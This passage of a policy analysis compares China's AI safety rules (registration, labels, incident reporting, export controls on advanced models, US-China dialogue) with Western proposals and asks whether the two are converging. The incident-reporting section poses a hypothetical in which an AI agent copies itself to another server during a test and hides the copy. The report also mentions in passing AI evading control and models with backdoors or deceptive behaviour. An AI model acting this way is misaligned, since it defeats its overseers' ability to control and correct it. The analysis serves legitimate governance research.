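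### Reporting and licensing of training

ControlAI, Aguirre and the MIRI researchers all propose requiring developers to report large training runs or seek permission for them. No known Chinese rule requires either. The 2023 measures on generative AI exempt research and internal use. In 2024, TC260 suggested registering systems above "a certain threshold" but did not give a figure.

A draft list of export controls from October 2026 includes numerical thresholds for advanced AI models. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, gives three criteria: more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. A model needs to meet only one of them, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in the magazine Nanfengchuang. California's SB 53 uses the same compute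 threshold to define a frontier model. But the Chinese draft applies only when a company transfers the technology abroad, so a company that trains such a model for domestic use reports nothing under it.

The markers can also disagree about the same model. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters in use, multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Many of the largest models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model has 2.5 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens:

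6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

The draft would restrict this model because of its size, although its training used less than a tenth of the draft's compute threshold. Scher and colleagues' proposal would have banned the training run. On compute alone, the model would fall just below the 10²⁵ threshold for registration under Aguirre's proposal.

The ranking test makes little sense as a safety measure. A model in tenth place leaves the top ten when a rival releases a better one, but it can still help an attacker as much as before. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson said officials would remove technologies from the list once they were no longer advanced, which is a reasonable way to protect a technological lead. MIRI, by contrast, wants limits to tighten over time.

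Chinese scholars have proposed something closer to a training licence in a model AI law, which has no official standing. The draft, written at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in a project led by the legal scholar Zhou Hui, would create a "negative list" of risky AI and require a government permit to develop or offer anything on it. Unlike registration, this requirement would apply before a product existed.

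### Reporting incidents

TC260 published guidelines on AI emergencies on 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0 of its risk framework. *AI Safety in China* describes three kinds of incident. Content incidents involve harmful or illegal output, such as hacking techniques. Data incidents include leaks, tampering and poisoned training data. Cyberattacks include attempts to alter a model or take it offline.

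A company grades an incident by the importance of the service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. There are four levels:

| Level | Example given |
|---|---|
| 1, especially major | Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security |
| 2, major | A mass leak of sensitive personal data |
| 3, significant | – |
| 4, general | – |

Before an incident, the company should set up a response team, run drills and monitor the model's inputs, outputs and parameters. During an incident, it classifies the problem, contains it by suspending the service or retraining the model, and notifies regulators if the incident is significant. Afterwards, it reviews what happened and updates its plans.

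The guidelines themselves are not binding. The duty to report incidents comes from the CAC's general measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on 1 November 2025 and cover harm to networks, systems or data from attacks, faults or human error. A company must report an incident that is at least "relatively major", for example one that exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Most companies have four hours to tell the provincial internet office, but the limit is one hour for incidents involving critical infrastructure.

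An AI company that discovers the theft of 3 million users' chat histories has to report it within four hours. If one of its agents copied itself to another of the company's servers during an internal test and hid the copy, the company would probably have nothing to report, provided that engineers found and deleted the copy, no customer lost data and the service kept running. Scher and colleagues or ControlAI would most want a government to know about the second incident.

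China's deadlines for reporting AI incidents are much shorter than those in California or the EU Code, but its reporting duty covers a narrower set of events. *AI Safety in China* notes that the TC260 guidelines refer only briefly to AI-driven cyberattacks and not at all to loss of control. Adding attempts by AI systems to evade control as a fourth kind of incident would be fairly easy, since the guidelines already call for response teams and a way to reach the regulator. Getting a company to report an embarrassing test result that nobody outside knows about would be harder.

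### The AI law

In its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans, the State Council said it was preparing a draft AI Law for the national legislature. In the 2025 plan, it mentioned only "advancing legislative work for the healthy development of AI".

Zhang Linghan, who led the other main scholars' draft, denies that the law has stalled. AI Safety in China summarises two essays in which Zhang argues that legislative plans aren't rigid blueprints and that AI needs changes across the whole legal system. Zhang says legislators could first adapt existing laws, such as the Road Traffic Safety Law for assisted driving, and pass "small, fast, and targeted" regulations before working up to a comprehensive law. This account fits what China has done since then fairly well, though a supporter of the law would be likely to make the same argument after a setback.

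The clearest example of adapting an existing law is the Cybersecurity Law, which China revised on 28 October 2025. A new Article 20 commits the state to support AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. The article sits in a chapter on "support and promotion" and gives developers no new duties, though a regulator could cite it as a basis for later rules.

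The scholars still want a single statute. Zhou and Zhang, with co-authors who included staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek, argued in *Science* in 2025 that China should simplify and harmonise its existing rules, possibly in a consolidated law. They approved of how those rules focus on services and spare research and open-source development, but suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because of the extreme risks of misuse. A law based on their advice might well be friendlier to industry than the current rules, so passing one wouldn't necessarily bring China closer to the transition plans.

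Courts are settling some of the questions that a statute would have answered. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that the Supreme People's Court takes a fault-based approach to generative AI software, so a victim must prove both harm and the provider's fault. The official commentary says that greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users, and the standard is stricter for robots. Hendrycks and colleagues favour a presumption of developer liability, which would go further.

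In November 2026 China's economic planning agency announced a larger programme, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports that cites Bloomberg. The plans included laws on data, computing power and algorithms, regulation of important uses of AI, and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The government would also monitor job losses, protect affected workers and revise outdated rules. The digest describes the protections as among the most comprehensive attempts anywhere to keep AI from escaping human control.

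That description is premature, because the plan gives no text, thresholds or timetable. The plan could still fill two of the gaps. A law on computing power could require companies to report large training runs, and life-cycle standards, unlike registration, could apply before launch. But the plan could just as easily lead to subsidies for data centres and another voluntary standard. Its proposal to legislate on data, computing power and algorithms looks more like Zhang's step-by-step approach than a return to a single AI Law.

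### The argument over open weights

Chinese companies have commercial reasons to give their models away. Graham Webster, in an August 2026 analysis for Tech Policy Press, points to the investment and talent that DeepSeek attracted by publishing its work. A company short of advanced chips struggles to serve millions of users while training its next model, and publishing the weights lets other people run the model on their own machines. People who build on Alibaba's Qwen may later buy the company's cloud services.

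The Chinese state has its own reasons to support open models. The Jamestown Foundation lists relief from American chip restrictions, a wider market for Chinese chips, and the spread of Chinese technical standards in developing countries. Cheap open models also undercut American companies that charge for access to closed ones.

Yuyuan Tantian also argues that open weights help safety. Training a leading model may take tens of thousands of chips, but testing one takes far fewer, so researchers and governments without a leading laboratory can find its flaws if they have the weights. The foreign tests of Kimi K3 showed that this is true, but finding a flaw doesn't remove it from the copies people have already downloaded.

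Supporters of restriction in China worry that criminals or terrorists could misuse a strong open model, and that China is handing valuable technology to its rivals. These two worries would lead to different rules. In July 2026, Reuters reported that the authorities had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. A government worried mainly about misuse would have as much reason to restrict access inside China as overseas. The Sinica Podcast carried a similar account from the consultancy Trivium that the state weighs the competitiveness of Chinese models against cybersecurity and its ability to control them.

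Zhang Linghan and He Jiaxin have proposed a compromise. They would spare open-source developers some obligations, such as registering their algorithms, on strict conditions:

- The release is non-profit.
- The developer publishes more than the weights, including its data sources, a description of the model and a risk assessment.
- The model contains no backdoors or deceptive behaviour.
- The developer monitors misuse and fixes flaws that users report.

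Several of China's best-known open models might fail the first condition, since their makers also sell access to them. The last condition is hard for any developer to meet, because a developer can publish a repaired version but can't make people install it. The proposal would at least make companies document the risks before release, which no Chinese rule now requires specifically for open weights.

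By August 2026 Beijing hadn't decided how to balance openness and control, though Webster noted that Xi had endorsed both. Jamestown thought "tiered governance" might follow, with different rules for models of different risk. Two months later the Commerce Ministry made the first concrete proposal.

### The October 2026 export controls

On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce and the science ministry published a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies that China bans or restricts for export (商务部, 2026). The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The public could comment until 15 November. Exporters must register before transferring any of the listed technologies abroad, a requirement that took effect immediately and applies until the final catalogue comes into force.

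The draft would ban some exports, including technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, models trained on China's "core data", and high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. Restricted technologies, which would need a licence, include AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities, models trained on "important data", and the most advanced models. Nanfengchuang also lists chips and computing clusters as restricted, and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions design technologies for certain stacked AI chips.

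According to Nanfengchuang, planning technology for agents is restricted if it can break a job into 20 or more steps, with at least 80% accuracy in the breakdown and 90% success on the steps. Coordination technology is restricted if it can get 60 or more agents to work together and also meets targets for speed and agreement. Because these thresholds measure how useful an agent is, an agent that performed its tasks poorly but was good at escaping supervision would not meet them.

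How the draft treats an advanced model depends mostly on how its owner takes it abroad. The table draws on the announcement, the ministry's explanations as reported by Xinhua, and *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report by the news site Caixin (财新网).

| Route abroad for a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Access through an API, website or app | Not covered |
| A small version that runs on a customer's device | Not covered |
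| Weights that are already public | Not covered |
| New publication of the weights | Automatic licence |
| Deployment on the company's own cloud overseas | Covered, but can qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installation in a foreign customer's data centre | Licence required |
| Sale of the technology to a foreign company | Licence required |

Nanfengchuang applied the draft to existing models. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks among the world's top ten. The controls would apply to ERNIE, which is closed, but not to the published versions of Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek, because anyone can already download them and they can no longer be recalled.

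Under China's draft, the government would learn of a release in advance and approve it automatically, which is roughly the reverse of what the transition plans propose. Hendrycks and colleagues call for an international ban on releasing the weights of the most dangerous models. The interim registration form covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination country, and the technology's intended use and value. The announcement doesn't mention safety tests. Yuyuan Tantian reported within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing.

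The Manus case helps explain the design of the licence for transferring ownership or control. Manus, a Chinese startup that made a popular AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for more than $2 billion. Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks. In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment for national security prohibited the purchase, and in August Manus announced that the deal was off. The licence would let officials stop a similar sale earlier, but it would do little to prevent someone in another country from downloading a model and using it to attack a hospital.

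The ban on malicious code technology is a real safety measure, and the ministry justified it partly by the need to keep AI under human control. But its scope is unclear. CAICT had already found that general coding models could produce working attack code, and the ministry presumably doesn't mean to ban those models. Yuyuan Tantian reported that companies' main concern was now whether the government would issue clearer guidance.

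Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concluded that Beijing isn't shutting off the outflow but "is making clear that it can". That seems right, because officials could stop granting licences automatically if a Chinese model frightened them enough. They would have to do so before the company published the weights.

### Slowing down and talking to Washington

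China's Foreign Ministry rejected the September 2026 calls from the West to slow AI development, and no Chinese law or official plan described here limits the pace of that development. The government has been more willing to discuss AI's dangers. After Trump visited China on 13–15 May 2026, the Foreign Ministry announced that he and Xi had a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

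The Chinese and American governments had last held talks on AI in May 2024. When Xi told Trump in autumn 2025 that AI offered good prospects for cooperation, the American side did not acknowledge that the two had discussed AI. By May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted the planned talks on AI protocols among the three most important results of the visit.

ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* quotes Bessent as saying the purpose of the talks was to "make sure nonstate actors don't get ahold of these models". In October, China's Commerce Ministry gave a very similar reason for banning exports of malicious code technology, warning of harm if non-state actors obtained it. But keeping advanced models away from non-state actors is hard to reconcile with automatic licences for publishing the weights, and any serious negotiation would have to address that conflict.

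The talks had little substance at first. The Next Web observed in May that the governments hadn't publicly agreed on what their "guardrails" would cover. Some experts saw an advantage in a limited agenda. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended exchanging technical practices, without negotiation, on cyber threats, weapons misuse and unreliable systems, and excluding export controls, open-source policy and access to American models from the talks. It also recommended that each delegation pair senior officials with technical experts, after the 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled.

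Their advice would make the talks easier to sustain and might build the trust that a larger agreement needs. But it would exclude several subjects the transition plans depend on. Scher and colleagues' treaty, for example, requires both sides to track chips and restrict training, which they would not do by exchanging good practice.

After the Washington summit in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue and an incident-communications channel for advanced AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), based on Reuters reporting, mentions both and an earlier agreement to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons. The channel could be useful if an AI agent from one country broke into the other's power grid, because each government could otherwise mistake an accident for an attack. Amodei had asked for something similar. The channel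 does not commit either government to limit what it trains or releases.

The presidents were expected to meet again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, according to a Guardian report cited by AiSeek. The September arrangement matters more for the transition plans than another meeting would, and its value depends on whether officials use it to tell each other about real incidents.

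A binding agreement faces obstacles on both sides. At a UN Security Council session in September 2025, China's vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu called for global consensus and urged the major powers to prevent an arms race in autonomous weapons. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the same meeting that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. China prefers to work through the UN and its own new organisation, WAICO, whose members would get easier access to Chinese technology under the export draft. Washington is unlikely to accept limits on training through either body.

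### Explanations for the gaps

Economic growth is the most obvious reason for China's caution about stricter rules. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports companies' warnings to regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and make it harder to win users abroad. The ministries consulted leading companies on the export draft, and lawyers who took part told Yuyuan Tantian that officials kept adjusting the technical limits as the industry changed. The long list of exemptions suggests that the companies persuaded regulators.

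China adopted registration and labelling rules even though registration delays products by months and labelling imposes costs on every platform. Both served the Party's interest in political control and public order. Requiring developers to report training runs serves no comparable interest, so economic objections to it have met less resistance.

Distrust of the United States explains more of the international gaps. Graylin and colleagues found that export controls and trade blacklists had replaced tariffs as the main Chinese grievance. Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading national security think tank, argues that Washington sees China's rise as a "tech war" and is repeating its past containment of the Soviet Union and Japan. Yuyuan Tantian describes Amodei's strategy as a club of democracies that controls the supply of AI technology and isolates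 its opponents. Because Amodei also wants to keep chips from China, a Chinese official who accepts that description would naturally hear his call to slow down as a request to stay in second place.

But China could require Alibaba to report a training run to Beijing without trusting Washington. Distrust also doesn't rule out concern about the technology. In the same interview, Li warned that people could lose control of advanced, self-learning AI, and that the two powers could misjudge each other and end up in a confrontation neither could contain.

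Some Chinese officials may think the worst risks are unlikely. The best evidence is CAICT's 2025 report, which gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority. However, the strictest safety provision in the export draft concerns malicious code. Chinese regulators and companies both seem ready to act on cyberattacks, where models have already demonstrated their abilities, but much less ready to act on dangers that are still mostly predictions. If so, a serious incident in a Chinese laboratory could change policy faster than another warning from abroad.

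The preference for narrow rules that Zhang describes explains well why China has no AI Law, but it can't explain the other domestic gaps. For example, a duty to report every training run above 10²⁶ operations would be about as small, fast and targeted as a regulation can be, and the Commerce Ministry has already put that threshold in a draft.

China's pursuit of growth and its low estimate of dangers that nobody has yet seen therefore seem to best explain the missing domestic measures, while distrust of Washington's motives seems to best explain the missing international ones. This is partly a guess, since Chinese officials rarely explain why they haven't done something. Some of the same gaps exist in the United States, where distrust of Washington's motives would not explain them.

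The table sets these measures beside those from the earlier cases.

| Measure | Position in late 2026 | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on public services before launch | Adopted | Registration with the CAC, mainly for content |
| Content labels | Adopted, though not a main demand of the plans | A mandatory standard for visible and hidden labels |
| Risk frameworks | Partly adopted | TC260's framework and company commitments, all voluntary |
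| Safety institute | Partly adopted | CnAISDA and state testing bodies with no known power to block a release |
| Incident reporting | Partly adopted | A binding duty for cybersecurity incidents and voluntary guidelines for AI |
| Limits on open weights | Partly adopted | Registration of some exports; a draft that would license new releases automatically |
| Reporting based on training compute | Not adopted | A threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the export draft, which doesn't cover training |
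| Licences for training | Not adopted | A scholars' proposal |
| Comprehensive AI law | Not adopted | A clause in the Cybersecurity Law, narrower rules and plans for further laws |
| Slowdown | Not adopted | Rejected by the Foreign Ministry |
| Binding international agreement | Not adopted | A dialogue and an incident channel with the United States |

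## Whether the cases show convergence

By late 2026 China had adopted or drafted measures similar to most of those in the transition plans. Whether this amounts to convergence depends on what each measure does, when it began and where its drafters got the idea.

### The cases side by side

The table combines the answers to the five questions. It has two rows for the measures that China adopted only partly or not at all, because their legal force differs so much.

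| Case | Legal force | Main target | When it applies | Who can refuse | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Binding | Prohibited content, with politics first | After training, before public launch | The CAC | 1,245 full registrations; no published refusals |
| Labels | Binding | Rumours, impersonation, fraud | When someone generates or publishes content | The CAC, mostly after launch | Named offenders and removals; no compliance rate |
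| TC260 framework | None | Nearly every AI risk, including weapons and loss of control | Every stage | Nobody | Work on standards that build on it |
| Company commitments | None | Product and data safety, some misuse | Mostly before release | The company itself | One staged release and one deliberately weakened model |
| CnAISDA and state testing | None | Catastrophic risks in CnAISDA's documents; cyber misuse and compliance in CAICT's tests | Mostly after release | Nobody | Ratings of 15 models by CAICT; no known test by CnAISDA |
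| Incident reporting | Binding for cybersecurity incidents | Leaks, faults, attacks | After an incident | – | Unknown for AI |
| Reports, licences and limits on training | Not adopted | – | – | – | A scholars' proposal for permits |

China may require the measures that the planners care about least and leave the ones they care about most voluntary. Counting how many of the five plans ask for each measure gives a rough test of this.

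| Measure | Plans that ask for it | Position in China |
|---|---|---|
| International agreement | 5 | Dialogue and an incident channel |
| Limits on training | 4 | None |
| Testing before release | 4 | Binding for content, voluntary for dangerous abilities |
| Registration or licensing of AI | 3 | Binding for public services only |
| Risk frameworks | 3 | Voluntary |
| Safety institutes | 2 | An association without powers |
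| Incident reporting | 0, with two milder endorsements | Binding for cybersecurity incidents |
| Content labels | 0 | Binding |

The conclusion holds for labels and fairly well for incident reporting. It does not hold for registration and testing, which China already requires, though to address different dangers from those that lead several planners to want them. China mostly lacks the measures at the top of the table, so calling them "voluntary" overstates what exists. It is more accurate to say that China's binding rules cover what reaches the public and leave developers to decide what happens inside their laboratories.

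The count weights every request equally, which is especially unfair to MIRI. Its plan would fail without limits on training, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues could drop safety institutes from theirs without much loss.

### How policies come to resemble each other

*Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* (Holzinger and Knill, 2005) identifies five mechanisms that can produce convergence.

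| Mechanism | How it works | Evidence in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Imposition | A powerful outsider forces a government to adopt a policy | None |
| International harmonization | Governments comply with binding international law | None between China and the United States |
| Regulatory competition | Governments adjust rules to keep their industries competitive | Some, mostly in favour of lighter rules |
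| Transnational communication | Governments learn from or copy one another, or work out a policy together | Strong for company commitments and CnAISDA, weaker elsewhere |
| Independent problem-solving | Governments face the same problem and respond alike without contact | Plausible for much of registration and the first labelling duty |

Holzinger and Knill measure the degree of convergence by how much the standard deviation between countries shrinks. Suppose someone scores governments from 0 to 10 on how strictly they check AI products before launch. China scores 2 and the United States 0 in 2022, and they score 6 and 4 in 2026. Both have become stricter, raising the average from 1 to 5, but the standard deviation is still 1, so they have not converged by this measure.

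Now suppose the same person scores only checks for dangerous abilities, and finds 0 for both countries in 2022, then 1 for China and 4 for the United States. The standard deviation has risen from 0 to 1.5, which is divergence. These scores are invented, but two people studying the same governments can disagree about convergence because they are scoring different things.

The theory also helps explain why the resemblances are so loose. Holzinger and Knill compare independent problem-solving to a rainstorm, in which nearly everyone reacts but some people open umbrellas and others put on hats. Governments that respond separately to a new technology should therefore match only in very general terms. Copying can also produce loose matches, because when a foreign model doesn't suit its institutions, a government often adopts only part of it. A loose resemblance alone therefore doesn't show whether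 a government copied or acted independently.

The theory of regulatory competition makes a more specific prediction. Holzinger and Knill report a widely shared expectation that governments will compete by weakening rules on how companies produce things, since those rules raise domestic production costs. Rules on the products themselves can become either stricter or laxer. Registration and labels are product rules, and a limit on training is a production rule, so the Chinese pattern fits. But it fits equally well with the Party's interest in controlling content. The theory also assumes competing market economies, an assumption that fits Chinese AI companies better than the state that supervises them.

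### What the dates rule out

A government can't copy a proposal that doesn't exist yet, and the earliest of the five plans dates from 2024.

| Chinese measure | Key dates | Could it come from the plans? | Closest earlier Western model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Algorithm filing, March 2022; generative AI, August 2023 | No | None for the procedure as a whole |
| Labels | First duty adopted November 2022; detailed rules drafted September 2024, issued March 2025 | No for the duty | For the details, the EU AI Act (2024) |
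| TC260 framework | September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Hardly for version 1.0; possibly for later versions | The US risk management framework |
| Company commitments | December 2024 | Possibly | The Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
| CnAISDA | February 2025 | Possibly | The British and American institutes, November 2023 |
| Compute threshold in the export draft | October 2026 | Possibly | A US executive order of 2023 |

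*China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) mentions a September 2024 draft of the labelling rules. China was therefore writing its detailed rules soon after the EU adopted the AI Act, and its drafters could have read the European text. But China had already required labels two years earlier, so the drafters didn't need Europe for the basic idea.

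In every case where a plan came early enough for China to have copied it, some Western government or group of companies had already done something more like the Chinese measure than the plan was. The plans are therefore unlikely to be the source of any of the six measures. Where a plan and a Chinese measure look alike, both may come from the same earlier debate.

A Chinese measure that predates the plans can't have been copied from them, though it could still draw on older foreign ideas. If the measure came later, its date shows only that copying was possible.

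### Traces of borrowing

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), a study of the lists that governments keep of their own AI systems, sensibly requires evidence of a link before claiming that a policy spread by a particular route. Such evidence could be a borrowed template, technical assistance, a shared professional network or the policymakers' own decisions. Without it, similar administrative problems or a limited vocabulary for describing AI can explain the likeness.

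The company commitments meet that standard best. Singer found that some of their wording matches the Seoul text exactly, and Zhipu signed both documents. Shanghai AI Laboratory openly built on Anthropic's policy and used British testing software. However, Holzinger and Knill's theory is about what governments adopt, and the borrowers here were mainly companies and a laboratory, with a ministry's industry alliance as organiser.

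CnAISDA's founders presented it as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes, so they had a model in mind. Holzinger and Knill use "emulation" for copying driven more by a wish to conform or not be left behind than by a search for a solution. A body created this way would likely acquire its name and foreign contacts before its staff and budget, as CnAISDA did. But some of its founders had worried about catastrophic risks for years, so they probably wanted it to do substantive safety work as well.

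For registration and labels, there is more evidence that foreign ideas circulated in China than that regulators copied foreign templates. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that while officials were drafting the rules on algorithms and deep synthesis, Chinese academics, companies and state media closely followed foreign debates, from New York City's demands for algorithmic transparency to deepfake videos made by BuzzFeed News. This rules out independent problem-solving in the strict sense, which assumes no communication at all. The rules still had strong domestic roots. For instance, Chinese technology companies persuaded regulators to replace the ominous term "deepfakes" with "deep synthesis".

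Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, likewise attribute the general direction of policy to domestic causes. They describe policy since 2017 as cycling between control and growth, following the leadership's view of the country's economy and technological strength. If they are right, some elements of China's policy come from foreign ideas, but when Beijing wants those ideas depends on domestic conditions.

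Later references to foreign work are harder to interpret. In March 2025, after the new labelling rules came out, Chen and Cen (2025) defended them in a Chinese newspaper commentary, *China's AI Content Labeling Reflects Proactive Global Governance*. They cited a projection from Europol, the EU's police agency, that up to 90% of online content might be synthetic by 2026. The commentary shows that foreign research was useful for justifying the rules, but it gives little evidence of who inspired them.

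According to the China Media Project, two scientists who contributed to the 2025 generative AI standards had earlier written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. Singer also convenes unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts (Singer 2026). Singer and Sheehan, two of the Western observers most associated with the idea of convergence, therefore belong to the networks that might bring it about. They know the people involved better than most critics do, but the Chinese experts they meet are probably those most interested in safety.

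The export draft's threshold of 10²⁶ operations matches one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to notify the government about models trained with more computation than that. Borrowing seems more likely than coincidence, because the Jamestown Foundation shows that Chinese legal scholars had studied American rules on model weights closely enough to notice that Washington had no legal tool for blocking published weights. But 10²⁶ is a round number that two governments could choose separately, and the Chinese draft uses it to control exports, while the American order used it to learn about training.

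*The international sources of policy convergence* (Busch and Jörgens, 2005) points out that different mechanisms can also work at different times. Labelling may be an example. China began with its own worries about deepfakes, and writers and officials later cited Europe to present the rules as part of an international norm.

### The case that convergence is real

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank headed by Sundeep Waslekar, makes the most ambitious recent case for convergence. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), republished by GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, presents its argument. The group argues that governments with very different politics now worry about the same four things: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators can't control. It argues that they are also settling on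 similar tools, namely compute thresholds around 10²⁶ operations, testing before release, and rapid reporting of serious incidents.

The evidence for convergence is appealing mainly because it is broad. South Korea has passed a law with a reference point near 10²⁶, a bipartisan draft in the US Congress aims for a similar threshold, and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, has a framework that increases scrutiny as a model's abilities grow. Agreement among so many governments and companies would be hard to dismiss as diplomacy between Washington and Beijing.

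The article makes a good case that Chinese experts recognise the four risks, but its Chinese examples are weak evidence that Chinese law addresses them. It says TC260's framework has a special tier for advanced systems near 10²⁶, but version 1.0 gave no number and the later grading factors don't include compute. Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework is voluntary, and China's incident rules probably wouldn't cover an AI that evaded control without causing other harm.

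MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) makes a narrower claim about willingness to cooperate. It collects statements by Chinese leaders and scientists, including a 2023 speech in which China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, wanted humanity to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". That is striking language for a government, and the speech predates all five plans. But the memo only lists statements, and MIRI has an interest in finding a willing partner because its proposed treaty depends on one.

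Sheehan's position is easier to defend because it requires less. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) argues for "AI safety in parallel," in which each country reduces the risks for its own security, whatever the other does, and the two exchange some knowledge of how to test models. Sheehan thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now. On this view, the two governments could adopt similar safeguards without trusting each other or sharing values.

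There is some sign that China's expertise in frontier AI safety is growing. Concordia AI found that the country's monthly output of papers on the subject rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a column in the Jewish World Review. Regulators would need such researchers if they wanted to test for dangerous abilities, though the papers themselves are not rules.

### The case that it is only verbal

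Colville of the China Media Project calls the convergence "imagined", and the strongest part of the argument is the timing. The 2025 standards had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so the companies that pledged red-teaming in December 2024 already knew that in practice it would mean using a bank of test questions with political violations at the top. Western readers who took "red-teaming" in the pledge to refer to weapons or escape from control were giving the word a foreign meaning.

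*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) offers a more systematic comparison, grading overlap as strong, moderate or weak based on 430 coded passages from 30 Chinese and 14 American documents. It found moderate overlap on licensing and registration, watermarking, model evaluations and outside audits, and weak overlap on risk assessments, disclosure and liability. In general, the two countries agreed more about risks than about what to do about them.

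A CAICT benchmark supports Colville particularly well. It tested models on hazardous chemicals but classed them under content security, alongside gambling and pornography. American evaluators usually ask whether a model makes it easier to build a weapon than an internet search would. A Chinese tester could complete the chemicals test by checking only that the chatbot declined to discuss them. However, the researchers also saw the content of tests becoming more alike, and their documents date from April 2024 or earlier, before TC260's framework and the company commitments.

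In *Why Trump and Xi Won't Cooperate on AI Safety* (2026), the journalist James Palmer attributes the difference to how the two sides understand AI. He writes that American technology leaders are preoccupied with superintelligence, while Chinese bureaucrats worry about technical failures and the economic and political effects of new technology, such as youth unemployment. Palmer also argues that the two states couldn't enforce shared standards even if they agreed on them, because Beijing can change its rules almost at will and American companies can lobby, sue and rely on a divided Congress not to act.

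The September 2026 summit bore out much of Palmer's pessimism. It produced the incident channel but no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", a clear example of convergence in name.

Sheehan has a reply to the point about political content. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a May 2026 conversation, he describes a pattern from China's handling of the internet that he calls "control, harness, govern". Officials first secure control of information, then spread the technology through the economy, and only then deal with its wider effects. For AI, he dates the first phase to 2021–2023 and thinks the third is just beginning. If he is right, political content heads the registration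 test because officials dealt with it first, and they may turn to other dangers later.

This is plausible, and the 2026 rules on companion chatbots fit it. But a third phase could just as well consist of rules on addiction, children and jobs, with nothing on weapons or loss of control. Sheehan is cautious about the outcome. When he asked people involved in version 2.0 of TC260's framework about its passages on safety, they said the subject was on the agenda but they didn't yet know what they thought about it. He also blames Chinese laboratories' weaker testing for frontier risks partly on legal compliance, which already takes up much of their effort.

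Sheehan also suggested, as a "half-baked take", that Beijing worries less than Washington about foreign terrorists using AI. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official responsible for China, disagreed. He thought Beijing doubted that AI added much to existing means of attack, and that this might be changing. Five months later, China's Commerce Ministry cited non-state actors when it proposed banning exports of malicious code technology, which supports Gewirtz's view. The proposal also weakens the claim that China's concern about misuse is only talk, at least for cyberattacks.

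Colville's argument remains strong for registration but doesn't cover every case. A year or more after he wrote, Z.ai delayed publishing its weights and Moonshot weakened its own model. Neither decision had any obvious connection with political content.

### Movement on the Western side

American policy changed more abruptly than Chinese policy, though most participants in this debate treat Western policy as fixed and ask whether China is approaching it. The moderate overlap on registration that *Promising Topics* found depended heavily on Biden's executive order. Much of that similarity disappeared when the American government rescinded the order, without any change in Chinese policy.

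*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes the American use of export controls in 2026 as a de facto licensing regime for AI models. By then, China had been checking public AI services before launch for almost three years. The United States had therefore moved towards China's position on the narrow question of whether officials should see a model before the public does. There is no sign that it was copying China. Sheehan urges Americans to learn from Chinese regulation, which suggests that they were not already doing so.

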